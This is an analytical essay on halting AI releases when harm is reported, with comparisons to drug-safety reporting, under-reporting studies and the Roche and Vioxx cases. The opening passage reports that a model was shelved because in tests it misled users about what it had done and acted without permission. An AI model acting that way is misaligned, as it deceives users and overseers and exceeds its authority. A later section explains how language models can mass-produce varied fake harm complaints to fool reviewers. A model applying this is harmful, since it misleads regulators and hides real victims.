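OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also began with an internal finding. The company had planned to release the model in October and considered it better than its predecessors at long tasks and writing. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* that in tests the model was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had or hadn't done, and that it sometimes went ahead without permission. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it had launched models in the past. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

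This case fits Zuckerberg's theory best. The public had not used GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI could have released it and waited for complaints. But customers would probably have noticed an agent that misled them and exceeded its instructions. The decision is weaker evidence of what a developer would do about harm that customers can't see or don't mind.

All four halts were fairly short, and none withdrew a model already on sale. They delayed research and future sales, and OpenAI says its new security standards came at "great cost". Withdrawing a popular product would also sacrifice current revenue and give customers an immediate reason to leave.

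### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will carry on and set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

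This is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's account of competition. He expects the market to reward a developer that takes the time to make its models safe, whereas Anthropic feared that a developer that stopped alone would lose its influence to less careful rivals. Both could be right about halts of different lengths. A delay of a few weeks may do a developer little harm and make its product more reliable, while a halt of a year could leave it far behind. None of the 2026 halts lasted long enough to settle the question.

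Even without the pledge, Anthropic paused some training that summer and delayed its next model in November. But the old pledge set out in advance when Anthropic should stop, which gave outsiders grounds to object if it didn't. They have no such standard for a pause that the company starts and ends as it sees fit. The revised policy puts more weight on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which may help outsiders learn about a danger but do not oblige Anthropic to halt in response.

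### Acting on a signal and revealing it

The halts are good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic will act on some harm signals even when doing so hurts them, but much weaker evidence that either company will disclose a signal when it would rather carry on. A developer that has decided to halt has already accepted most of the losses, so explaining why does little further harm and may improve its reputation. A developer that wants to keep selling still has all of those losses to avoid, as in the earlier comparison between reporting and hiding.

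The public record cannot show how often companies choose to hide a signal and carry on. OpenAI's September pause and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra both began with evidence from inside the company. The record of halts would look the same whether those were the only two serious internal signals that year or OpenAI had kept quiet about 18 more. In one known case, the German wiki, OpenAI did keep quiet. The company said it did not disclose the episode because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

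Both decisions also came within about ten weeks of OpenAI admitting its part in the Hugging Face attack, when journalists and outside investigators were looking closely at the company. OpenAI had more reason than usual to expect someone to discover anything it hid. None of the four halts began with an injury to an ordinary user, which only the victim and the company's complaints desk may know about.

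## The case that open complaint channels will be abused

A body that can halt the model could learn about such injuries by letting anyone report them, including people who would profit from a halt. The invented chatbot has to stop in its first week if reviewers verify three serious harms. If the halt costs its developer $100 million, each of the three reports accounts for about $33 million of that loss, though it may have taken only ten minutes to write.

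The sender may not have to prove the complaint either. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require proof that a drug caused the reported side effect, and the reports in its database are unverified, according to *Rhabdomyolysis or Severe Acute Hepatitis*, a study of reports on a dietary supplement. This works for catching early suspicions because the FDA can investigate before it acts. A halting rule may leave less time to investigate. If a regulator applied OpenAI's 30-minute rule for internal alerts to outside complaints, an anonymous message claiming that a chatbot had talked someone into suicide would stop the release, because nobody could disprove it in half an hour.

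### Who gains from inflated reports

Plaintiffs' lawyers, who represent people suing a company, have an obvious financial interest in harm reports. Most Americans injured by a drug cannot afford hourly legal fees, so their lawyers typically work for a share of any payout, according to testimony in InsuranceNewsNet's *House Judiciary Subcommittee on Constitution and Civil Justice Hearing*. A halt would strengthen the case, but reports can help without one. Schachtman Law's *Lawsuit Industry Advertising Indirectly Stimulates Adverse Event Reporting* describes lawyers using reports to argue that a manufacturer had notice of a danger. The legal scholar Tippett (2017) told Congress that lawyers' advertisements for drug-injury clients on national US television cost about $114 million in a single year.

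A rival could gain the developer's customers if the model were halted, and it has the expertise to find faults. Amazon, whose researchers' report led to the Fable 5 shutdown, is such a rival. But the bypass they reported was real, and Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, so it had reasons to dislike the shutdown. A less scrupulous competitor could send officials a report with weaker evidence.

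Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and buy them back later, so they profit if the price falls in between. Someone who has sold short $50 million of a listed developer's shares makes $2 million if a halt to its model lowers the price 4%, even if the halt ends the next day and the complaint that caused it turns out to be false.

Other people may want a halt for reasons besides money. Some campaigners may feel that a good cause excuses an exaggerated report. A government that wants to protect its own AI companies could cite complaints about a foreign model to justify banning it. Users may report a new version as harmful because they want the old one back. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose systems for the public to report problems with AI, but concede that people may try to "game" them. They point to review bombing,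 in which a crowd posts hostile reviews of a product.

A developer's supporters can abuse the same channel to prevent a halt. Suppose the invented chatbot's reviewers can examine 50 reports a week, and 30 genuine ones arrive during the 10% stage. The reviewers verify all 30, and the 21st stops the release. But if supporters add 470 trivial complaints worded to sound serious, and the reviewers take the reports in random order, they will reach only about three of the genuine ones that week, and the release will continue.

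How often rivals, short sellers or governments would do any of this is guesswork, but the conditions under which it would pay are fairly clear. Let G be the sender's gain from a halt, q the amount by which a batch of false reports raises the chance of one, and c the cost of producing the batch. If r is the chance that someone traces it to the sender, and P is the penalty, sending it pays on average when

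qG > c + rP.

Suppose a rival would gain $10 million from a halt and the batch of complaints costs $1,000. If nobody can trace the batch, it is profitable as long as it raises the chance of a halt by more than one in 10,000. With a 5% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, it has to raise the chance by more than about one in 200. That is still easy to achieve, particularly early in a release, when three verified harms are enough to cause a halt.

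### Four reasons for the same rise

Reports about the invented chatbot rise from 10 one week to 40 the next, while its use stays the same. At least four things could have happened:

| What happened | Serious harms that week | Where the 40 reports came from |
|---|---|---|
| More harm | 160, up from 40 | One victim in four reported, as before |
| More attention | 40, as before | A news story prompted every victim to report |
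| Organised true reports | 40, as before | A support group found the 30 silent victims and helped them report |
| Invented reports | 40, as before | Ten victims reported and somebody made up the other 30 |

Someone who only counts reports cannot tell whether harm has increased or whether attention or a support group has led more people to report it. If harm has increased, the developer should look for a recent change to the model and perhaps reverse it. If more people are reporting the same amount of harm, the chatbot is no more dangerous than it was last week, but last week's count was too low.

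Only invented reports are fraud, because fraud requires knowingly saying something untrue. In coordinated reporting, an organised group sends reports, true or false, to bring about a decision. If the reports are true, the group is using the channel as intended, even if it also hopes to damage the company.

Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity, warnings, advertising or lawsuits rather than by a rise in harm. It can happen without bad intent. A patient who never connected a hospital stay with a chatbot's advice may do so after reading about a similar case. Others will sincerely make the same connection but be mistaken. *Population-scale identification of differential adverse events*, a study of drug reports during the Covid-19 pandemic, set aside reports from people without medical training partly because panic might have led them to over-report. An official warning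 can have the same effect as a news story, so a regulator should be slow to treat a rise in reports after its own warning as confirmation of the harm.

### Regulators and defence lawyers

Two FDA officials, Monica Muñoz and Gerald Dal Pan, have made the most credible version of this complaint, since they neither sell drugs nor bring lawsuits over them. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) describes how they used an algorithm to identify reports connected with lawsuits, then compared the signals in the FDA's database with and without those reports. Most of the signals were the same, but about 4% appeared only when the lawsuit reports were removed. This effect, in which a large number of other reports hides a real signal, is called masking. Lawsuits over one drug can therefore make it harder to notice the side effects of another, even if every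 claimant is telling the truth. Muñoz and Dal Pan add that advocacy groups and programmes sponsored by drug companies can also affect how promptly regulators find a signal.

Lawyers on the companies' side go further. Silverman (2020), in *Gaming the System*, argues that advertising drives litigation from start to finish. He works for Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a firm known for defending companies in product lawsuits, and wrote the report for the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, which campaigns to limit such suits. Schachtman Law, which calls plaintiffs' lawyers "the lawsuit industry", is also partisan, but it gives a plausible account of how advertising leads to reports. A viewer phones the law firm, staff interview the caller and obtain medical records, and the FDA receives a report months later. Tippett and Brian Chen's *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting*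 (2020) found that advertising had no significant effect on reports. Schachtman Law rejects that finding because the study looked for a rise within two months.

Even if advertising does produce reports, they may be true. Tippett says that lawyers generally don't make up drug injury claims "out of thin air" but watch systems such as the FDA's for emerging problems. This can create a loop in which lawyers notice a signal in the database and advertise for clients, whose reports then enter the same database and make the signal look stronger, even if nobody has lied and the drug is no more harmful than before.

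### When a chatbot writes the complaint

Complaining used to take time, research and some expertise, which discouraged people with a weak case, as TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* points out. The effort also discouraged fraud. At half an hour each, 1,000 invented reports would take 500 hours to write, which would cost $15,000 at $30 an hour. A language model can produce them for a few dollars and give each complainant a different age, injury and way of writing, so reviewers can no longer rely on repeated phrases to spot a fake batch.

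Harm from a chatbot is particularly easy to fake because the main evidence is often just the text of a conversation. A developer can check a transcript against its logs, but a regulator would need the developer's help to do so. A genuine transcript can also mislead. Dai and colleagues note that when users were complaining about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, some provoked dangerous answers to show what the model would do. Such a transcript would match the logs even though nobody had followed the advice.

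Sincere complaints are already straining public bodies. Complaints to British councils used to run to about two pages, and most are now about ten times as long, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which draws on *Guardian* reporting. One adviser to employers said that AI-written letters inflate minor incidents into serious offences. That would matter for a halting rule that counts only "serious" harms, because a user who asks an AI to help describe a few bad nights' sleep might end up with a complaint about a psychiatric injury. South Africa's financial ombudsman now receives 150-page submissions citing invented court cases, and The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk* reports that staff have to research the cases whether or not they are real.

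The evidence for a large increase in complaints is weaker. Transport for London received a record 4,769 requests for information in 2025–26, but that was only 5% more than the previous peak. These cases also don't amount to organised fraud, since many of the people involved trusted what a chatbot wrote for them.

Charging people to file complaints would restore some of the old deterrent. National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints* suggests that court fees in England and Wales, which start at £35 and rise to £10,000 for claims above £200,000, can filter out AI-written lawsuits. But people who had just been injured would also have to pay a fee to report harm, and the fee would hardly deter a short seller expecting to make $2 million.

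### The reply on behalf of organised complainants

Closing or narrowing the channel would block reports of real harm as well as false ones. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that when harm is spread thinly over many people, the developer may be unable to detect it unless those people report it.

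*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) observes that people who have been harmed often cannot tell whether theirs was an isolated case. If a bank's algorithm refuses someone a loan, that person sees one refusal, and discrimination becomes visible only when many applicants compare their results. Victims therefore have a good reason to organise that has nothing to do with manipulation. The paper gives the example of FairFare, which collected pay data from drivers for ride-hailing apps. Drivers already suspected that the companies underpaid them, but the pooled figures were much harder to dismiss than individual complaints and led to legislation.

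A large number of complaints can bring a quick response. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT about a week after users began complaining on social media. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives developing severe delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT, but their accounts brought no comparable response. Dai and colleagues accept that this problem was harder to fix, but suspect the response was also weaker because the accounts read as separate personal stories. If so, a campaign collecting them might have brought a faster response.

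Lawyers can also report harm that health professionals overlook. Patients and lawyers sent most of the reports of hair loss linked to docetaxel, a cancer drug. *Impact of Reporter Type on Signal Detection of Cancer Therapy-Induced Alopecia* concludes that this inflated the signal, which was much weaker in reports from health professionals. But it also suggests that doctors concentrate on life-threatening side effects and may give hair loss a low priority, although it matters a great deal to patients. A regulator that used only doctors' reports would get a less distorted count but learn less about what patients experience.

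Developers could also dismiss real complaints by calling them a "campaign". The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees freedom of information in the UK, says in *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence* that public bodies may consider refusing requests when a group uses AI to send "a high volume of related requests as part of a campaign". That may be reasonable for document requests, but it would be a dangerous rule for injury reports. If one fault injures 200 users, they will send many similar reports, and they may well have organised and used AI to write them. A developer that could exclude "campaigns" from its count could therefore exclude the cases that ought to stop a release.

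The use of AI is also a poor reason to dismiss a complaint. AI helps people who write poorly or do not know the law. mySociety, a charity that builds tools for contacting public bodies, says in *New ICO guidance* (2026) that easier contact is good for individuals, while acknowledging the burden on staff.

Reviewers could instead check a random sample. Suppose a group sends 1,000 reports and reviewers check 50. If 45 are genuine, about 900 of the full set probably are too, whoever organised them. If only five are genuine, the chatbot may still have harmed about 100 people, and throwing out the whole batch would miss them. Checking 50 reports takes the same work whether the group sends 1,000 or 10,000, so organisers gain much less by flooding the channel. However, reviewers would have to reach the people who complained and read their conversations, and for a chatbot that usually means asking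 the developer for its logs.

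## How much drug harm goes unreported or is reported late

Reviewers who check a sample of complaints learn how many are genuine, but they learn nothing about victims who never complained. Drug safety researchers have tried for decades to measure under-reporting, which is the share of real harms that never reaches the reporting system, whatever the reason.

### Counting the reports that never arrived

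Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, found 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated under-reporting. The methods varied widely, but in each study researchers collected data intensively to find drug reactions among a group of patients, then worked out how many had been reported to a local, regional or national system. If they found 50 reactions and three had been reported, under-reporting was 94%.

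The median across the 37 studies was also 94%. The interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the results, ran from 82% to 98%. Small differences in these percentages greatly change an estimate of harm based on reports. If 82% of reactions go unreported, there are between five and six reactions for every report. At 94% there are about 17, and at 98% there are 50. A hundred reports could therefore mean anything from about 560 to 5,000 reactions, and about half the results fell outside that range.

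Severity explains some of the variation in under-reporting. In five of the ten studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions but 80% for the more serious ones, so family doctors reported a much larger share of the serious cases. Seriousness seemed to matter less in hospitals, where the median was 95% for serious or severe reactions in five of the eight studies. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%, perhaps because doctors more easily recognise a reaction already associated with the drug.

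Nobody can safely apply the 94% figure to a particular drug. The intensive searches used to measure under-reporting are also imperfect. They miss some reactions, which makes under-reporting look lower than it is, and they may include illnesses the drug did not cause, which can make it look higher. All the studies are at least 20 years old, and Hazell and Shakir called for research on whether online forms and direct reports from patients would help. They also could not say how missing reports had affected regulators' decisions.

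Under-reporting was lower for the invented chatbot than for most drugs. At the 10% stage, its reviewers verified 15 of 40 serious harms, so under-reporting was about 63%. If it had been 85%, as Hazell and Shakir found for specific serious drug reactions, only six of the 40 would have come to light, far fewer than the 21 needed to stop the release. Under-reporting for real chatbots could be higher or lower, since developers have logs of the conversations but users often have no doctor who might file a report.

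### Why doctors and nurses stay silent

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why health care professionals don't report harmful drug reactions. It grouped the reasons using a list of "deadly sins" that the researcher Inman drew up in 1976 and others later expanded. Knowledge and attitudes mattered a great deal, while age, sex and experience made little difference.

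The most common reasons for not reporting, by number of studies, were ignorance and lethargy. Ignorance, which appeared in 56 studies, means that professionals could not recognise a reaction or did not know what, how or where to report. Lethargy, which appeared in 55, includes lack of time, lack of interest and forgetfulness. On average, about 38% of respondents cited ignorance and 33% cited lethargy.

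In 29 studies, professionals feared looking ridiculous if they reported a mere suspicion, and in 22 they thought it almost impossible to be certain that a particular drug was responsible. Reporting schemes exist to collect suspicions, which doctors hold back if they wait for certainty. In 30 studies, professionals believed that companies had already documented the serious reactions by the time a drug went on sale.

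Fear of a lawsuit, a motive closer to concealment, appeared in 19 studies, and about a fifth of respondents cited it. A doctor who prescribes the wrong dose and keeps quiet to avoid a lawsuit is hiding evidence of harm. Surveys may understate how often this happens, because it is easier to admit to being busy than to hiding a mistake. None of the 65 studies described the people who failed to respond, and a doctor who ignores reporting forms may well ignore questionnaires too. The surveys suggest that lack of effort and doubt account for most missing reports, but they do not measure how many reports each reason prevented.

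A dangerous product can go undetected even if nobody conceals anything. Suppose that the invented chatbot causes ten serious harms in its first week, five times its limit, and that each victim independently has a 6% chance of reporting. There is a 54% chance that nobody reports, in which case the developer could truthfully announce that it had received no complaints. Missing reports also weaken the statistical tests that regulators run on their databases, but in this case regulators would have no reports to test.

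### Getting more people to report

If the main obstacles are ignorance and lack of effort, training and simpler forms ought to help. Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals*, reviewed the evidence for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. They found 15 studies, eight of them randomised trials, all in large hospitals in rich countries. The most promising approach combined a teaching session with a reminder card and a report form. It had these effects compared with usual practice:

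| Type of report | Increase in reports | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drug reactions | 3.00 times | 1.53 to 5.90 | 5 |
| Serious reactions | 3.30 times | 1.51 to 7.21 | 5 |
| Reactions with strong evidence that the drug was the cause | 2.48 times | 1.11 to 5.57 | 5 |
| Unexpected reactions | 4.72 times | 1.75 to 12.76 | 4 |
| Reactions to new drugs | 8.68 times | 3.40 to 22.13 | 2 |

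The intervals are wide, and Shalviri and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low, so the true effects could be substantially different. The largest estimates are for unexpected reactions and new drugs, which is encouraging because regulators know least about these. But even if training tripled the share of reactions that doctors report from 6% to 18%, 82% would still go unreported. The benefit may not last either, since García-Abeijon and colleagues note that the rise in reporting after such sessions fades with time.

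Making reports easier to file may also help. In one study, adding questions about drug reactions to a hospital discharge form roughly doubled the number of reports (2.06 times, interval 1.11 to 3.83), though Shalviri and colleagues rated this evidence as low-certainty too. The evidence for several other ideas was of very low certainty, so they could not tell whether those ideas worked. These included emails to doctors and nurses, a link to the reporting form in patients' electronic records, and packages that combined education with payments and fines.

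None of the 15 studies counted false reports, although Shalviri and colleagues had made these one of their two main measures. A training session that triples reports could therefore also triple mistaken ones. Reports of reactions with strong evidence that the drug was the cause rose nearly as much as reports overall, which suggests that the extra reports were not mostly worthless, but the intervals are too wide to be sure.

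### Late reports from drug companies

Drug companies have less excuse than busy doctors for not reporting harm, because the law requires them to report it and they can hire people to do so. In the United States, a manufacturer must tell the FDA within 15 days of learning of a serious and unexpected reaction. "Serious" reactions include death, life-threatening illness, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. "Unexpected" reactions are those not listed on the drug's label. If the same rule applied to the invented chatbot, a report made on time could still arrive after the chatbot had reached all its users, which happens after 14 days.

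*Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) found that companies missed the deadline for 160,383 of 1.6 million reports (9.9%) from January 2004 to June 2014, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*. Of the late reports, 40,464 involved a death. Companies sent 88.3% of reports involving a death on time, compared with 90.7% of the others.

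Companies were late with 11.7% of death reports and 9.3% of other reports. If they had reported deaths as promptly as everything else, about 8,000 fewer reports would have been late, around 5% of all late reports. So a special reluctance to report deaths, if it existed, would explain only a small share of the late reports. But this comparison would not reveal a company that delayed all damaging reports, fatal or not.

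One innocent explanation for the gap is that companies may spend longer verifying a death. Karaca-Mandic told the Minnesota Daily in *Study finds drug manufacturers late in reporting adverse events* that an investigation can take more than 15 days, but also said some firms might selectively withhold bad news. BioPharma Dive quotes a Tufts University researcher who thinks speed should not take priority over accuracy. It is reasonable to worry about rushed conclusions, but the FDA asks for the raw report first and accepts the results of an investigation later.

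More than 5% of the reports involving a death took over 90 days, compared with about 4% of the others. Andrews (2015), in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, writes that the researchers saw no plausible practical reason for delays of months. Marinovic concluded that either the rules were unreasonable or the FDA enforced them weakly. Rita Redberg, then chief editor of the journal that published the study, blamed a lack of consequences, saying companies had faced no disciplinary action for late reports.

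The true record may be worse than these figures, because the study covered only reports that eventually arrived and relied on dates the companies supplied. According to Andrews, a company can avoid the deadline by classing a reaction as less than serious or by misstating when it first heard about the reaction, and the FDA has sent companies warning letters about both practices. Doing either knowingly would be concealment. Ma suggested encouraging patients and doctors to report directly to the FDA. Only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports went there directly in 2013, so companies controlled the timing of nearly all the rest.

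### The reports that Roche did not assess

In early 2012 the MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, carried out a routine inspection of the drug company Roche. That June the European Medicines Agency (2012) announced that Roche had never evaluated about 80,000 reports from the United States to see whether it should pass them on as suspected reactions. The reports included 15,161 deaths. They came from a support programme that dated back to 1997, according to a Reuters story carried by Fox News.

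Roche later put the number of unreported events at 23,000, of which 13,000 were fatal, according to PharmaTimes' *Roche Kadcyla OK, drugs cleared as safe after EU probe*. The number of deaths is weak evidence that the drugs caused harm. The programme helped patients with insurance and the delivery of their medicines, so its staff recorded every death, whatever the cause. Some of Roche's medicines treat cancer, and some patients would have died of their disease.

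The High Court judgment *Roche v SOS for Health* (Carr, 2014), which concerned a later inspection, explains how the reports went missing. Genentech, a company in the Roche group, ran the programme with contractors. The MHRA found that Genentech and one contractor, McKesson, had received reports of harm and failed to pass them on. It classed three of its findings about Roche as "critical" but decided not to refer them for a possible criminal investigation. In 2013 Genentech discovered about 1.2 million more records from the programme, which suggests it did not know what records it held.

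Roche said its failure to report "was not intentional". The public evidence fits that explanation better than concealment, and the case differs from those in which drug companies withheld trial results they had already analysed. However, the European Medicines Agency keeps material from such proceedings confidential, so outsiders cannot fully check Roche's account. Whatever its motives, Roche avoided the cost of evaluating the reports and the risk of finding something unwelcome in them.

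The European authorities took more than five years to decide what to do. Roche faced a possible fine of up to 5% of its annual EU turnover, or about $685 million according to European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*. In *Pharma investigations* (2017), the European Commission announced that it had closed the case without a penalty. Taylor's *European Regulatory Roundup* (2017) reports that the Commission was satisfied that Roche had accepted the findings and corrected its failings. The Commission also relied on reviews of the missing data, which found no reason to change the drugs' authorisations.

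Prescrire's *Drug companies' impunity from EU authorities* (2019) calls this decision "extremely conciliatory" but argues that the Commission can fine a company only if it refuses to cooperate and its breach has substantial consequences for public health. The text that Carr quotes also covers breaches that affect more than one EU country, allows fines for negligence, and treats cooperation as one factor for the Commission to weigh. The Commission therefore appears to have had more freedom to punish Roche than Prescrire suggests.

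The lack of new safety concerns is a weak reason for leniency, because neither Roche nor the regulators could have known that the missing reports raised none until someone assessed them. Without a routine inspection, that assessment might never have happened.

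## Drug companies that withheld trial data on harm

Roche may not have known what its unassessed reports contained. Merck, which made the painkiller Vioxx, had counted the heart attacks and deaths in its trials but did not always give those counts to doctors and regulators.

Vioxx (rofecoxib) went on sale in the United States in May 1999 and earned Merck more than $2.5 billion a year. Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004. According to Nissen (2006), in *ADAPT*, a data and safety monitoring board had recommended stopping a trial of the drug because patients taking it had significantly more heart and circulation problems than patients on a placebo. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate of 40,000 to 60,000 deaths from the drug in the United States, while *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* puts the number of deaths at about 10,000.

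Thousands of lawsuits followed, and the case is unusually well documented because the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained Merck's memos, emails and trial data. But many of the researchers who analysed these documents had worked for the plaintiffs, and some of Merck's main defenders worked for the company.

### A trial without a placebo

Merck sold Vioxx as a painkiller that caused fewer ulcers and less bleeding than older drugs. To prove this, it ran a trial called VIGOR on 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The trial randomly assigned each patient to Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. Serious stomach problems were about half as common on Vioxx. Merck hoped to use this result to remove a warning about stomach side effects from the drug's label.

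The article on the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 said very little about heart attacks. According to Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, it reported that heart attacks were less common on naproxen (0.1%) than on Vioxx (0.4%), a relative risk of 0.2. For stomach problems, the article divided the risk on Vioxx by the risk on naproxen, the usual way to present a trial of a new drug. For heart attacks, it divided the risk on naproxen by the risk on Vioxx. A relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen is the same as a relative risk of 5 for Vioxx, but it makes the result look like a benefit of naproxen.

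The VIGOR paper suggested that naproxen had protected patients' hearts by preventing blood clots. To explain the whole difference in heart attacks between the two groups, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five of the heart attacks that its patients would otherwise have had. Shari Targum, who reviewed the data for the FDA, noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the idea. VIGOR could not test it either, because none of its patients took a placebo.

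A company that compares its product only with a rival's can present a harm as the rival's benefit. Suppose the invented chatbot contributes to four serious harms per million sessions and a competitor's to one. The developer could claim that the competitor's chatbot is unusually good at preventing self-harm. Finding out whether one chatbot causes harm or the other prevents it would require a comparison with people who use neither.

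In February 2001 an FDA advisory committee discussed whether naproxen protected the heart or Vioxx harmed it. Berman blames the committee for playing down the risk and failing to ask for more studies. He also points out that seven of its ten invited experts had declared interests that the FDA did not describe in detail. Those interests are a fair concern, but the committee also had reason to be uncertain, because the VIGOR trial alone could not answer the question. The FDA did not change Vioxx's label until April 2002, almost two years after Merck gave it the trial's results.

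### Three missing heart attacks

The published percentages represented 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and four on naproxen. Three more patients on Vioxx had heart attacks in the month after the researchers stopped counting them. In December 2005 the journal's editors published a warning about the paper, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, which set out the figures with and without the three:

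| Patients | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk on Vioxx | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, without the three | 17 | 4 | 4.25 | 1.39 to 17.37 |
| All, with the three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 | 1.68 to 20.13 |
| Those with no medical need for aspirin, without the three | 9 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.63 to 10.02 |
| Those with no medical need for aspirin, with the three | 12 | 4 | 3.00 | 0.91 to 12.78 |

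The lower half of the table matters because doctors give low-dose aspirin to people at high risk of a heart attack. VIGOR did not allow patients to take aspirin, and the few who probably should have been taking it had eight heart attacks on Vioxx and none on naproxen. The VIGOR paper concluded that these patients faced a different risk from the rest, which would have reassured a doctor whose patients did not need aspirin. The editors called that conclusion misleading because all three missing heart attacks happened to patients who did not need aspirin. Even with those three included, the numbers in that group are too small to rule out chance.

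Merck said that the three heart attacks came after a cut-off date fixed in advance. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's investigators, told Pharm Exec that the monitoring board had set the date. This defence is reasonable up to a point, because without a fixed date researchers could stop counting on whichever day made the drug look best.

But in *What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, Krumholz, Ross and colleagues (2007) criticize VIGOR for having two cut-off dates. The trial's researchers counted stomach problems for a month longer than heart attacks, and their paper did not mention the difference. The extra month could add evidence that Vioxx was good for the stomach, but not that it was bad for the heart.

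The authors also had time to add the missing cases. Curfman and colleagues cite a memo from 5 July 2000 as evidence that at least two authors knew of the three heart attacks at least two weeks before they submitted the first of two revisions, and four and a half months before publication. A diskette also showed that somebody had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before it was first submitted. A cut-off date for heart attacks does not obviously explain that deletion.

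Even so, omitting the three cases lowered the relative risk only from 5 to 4.25. Either figure would have alarmed a doctor who saw it stated as a risk of Vioxx. The reversed comparison and the untested theory about naproxen probably did more to hide the danger than the omission did.

Merck did send these cases to the FDA, in August 2000, and the agency made them public the following February. Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, stressed the public disclosure in a reply to Krumholz and colleagues. He added that the journal complained only after lawyers in the Vioxx lawsuits had sought its editor's testimony. The editors say they learned of the three heart attacks in 2001 but believed until November 2005 that the authors had not known about them in time to include them in the paper.

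The journal also had a financial reason not to scrutinize the paper. According to Berman, it sold 929,000 reprints of the VIGOR paper, mostly to Merck, for between $697,000 and $836,000. A correction would have made the reprints much less useful to Merck's sales staff, though nobody has established that the money influenced the editors.

Vioxx's competitor, celecoxib, is a simpler example of a conveniently chosen cutoff date. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a paper that credited celecoxib with fewer stomach ulcers than other painkillers after six months of treatment. Its authors already had results for the full 12 months, which showed no advantage. Including the later results would have removed celecoxib's main selling point, while the month missing from VIGOR would have made a known danger look somewhat worse.

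### The chair's contract with Merck

On 6 March 2000, 11 days before VIGOR ended, the chair of its monitoring board signed a contract to advise Merck on Vioxx and related drugs. Krumholz and colleagues quote its terms, which covered "market development" and "strategic product planning" as well as research. Merck agreed to pay him $5,000 a day for 12 days over two years.

He also owned Merck shares. Under the company's guidelines, board members should not have investments large enough to call their independence into question, and Krumholz and colleagues think his shareholding broke that rule. Mayer replied that the accusation came "with particularly ill grace" from people paid by plaintiffs' lawyers for their opinions. The chair denied any conflict, saying the board had already finished its work.

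He signed after the board's formal meetings had ended, but a company and a consultant usually discuss a contract before signing it, and someone who hopes for such work has a reason not to upset the company. This does not establish that he treated Vioxx leniently. In December 1999 the board had told Merck to analyse the trial's heart problems, which a board determined to protect the drug would have been unlikely to do.

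The board's expertise may have been a bigger limitation. Mayer describes its members as rheumatologists, gastroenterologists and a biostatistician, "a fitting line-up" for a study of stomach problems in people with arthritis. His list includes no cardiologist, although the most important harm turned out to be heart attacks.

### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. These trials compared Vioxx with a placebo, so the theory about naproxen could not explain any extra deaths. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) used documents from the lawsuits to compare what Merck's staff calculated with what the company told the FDA and what it published.

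The two main trials were protocol 091, which followed 692 patients with possible or probable Alzheimer's disease for a year, and protocol 078, which followed 1,457 people with mild cognitive impairment for up to four years. In April 2001 a Merck statistician found that 34 patients on Vioxx had died, compared with 12 in a placebo group of almost equal size. After adjusting for age and sex, the statistician estimated that patients on Vioxx were 2.99 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77).

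Three months later Merck sent the FDA different figures and concluded that they did not identify a specific increased risk:

| Trial | Deaths in the internal analysis, April 2001 | Deaths reported to the FDA, July 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol 091 | 13 on Vioxx, 3 on placebo | 14 on Vioxx, 8 on placebo |
| Protocol 078 | 21 on Vioxx, 9 on placebo | 15 on Vioxx, 9 on placebo |
| Both | 34 on Vioxx, 12 on placebo | 29 on Vioxx, 17 on placebo |

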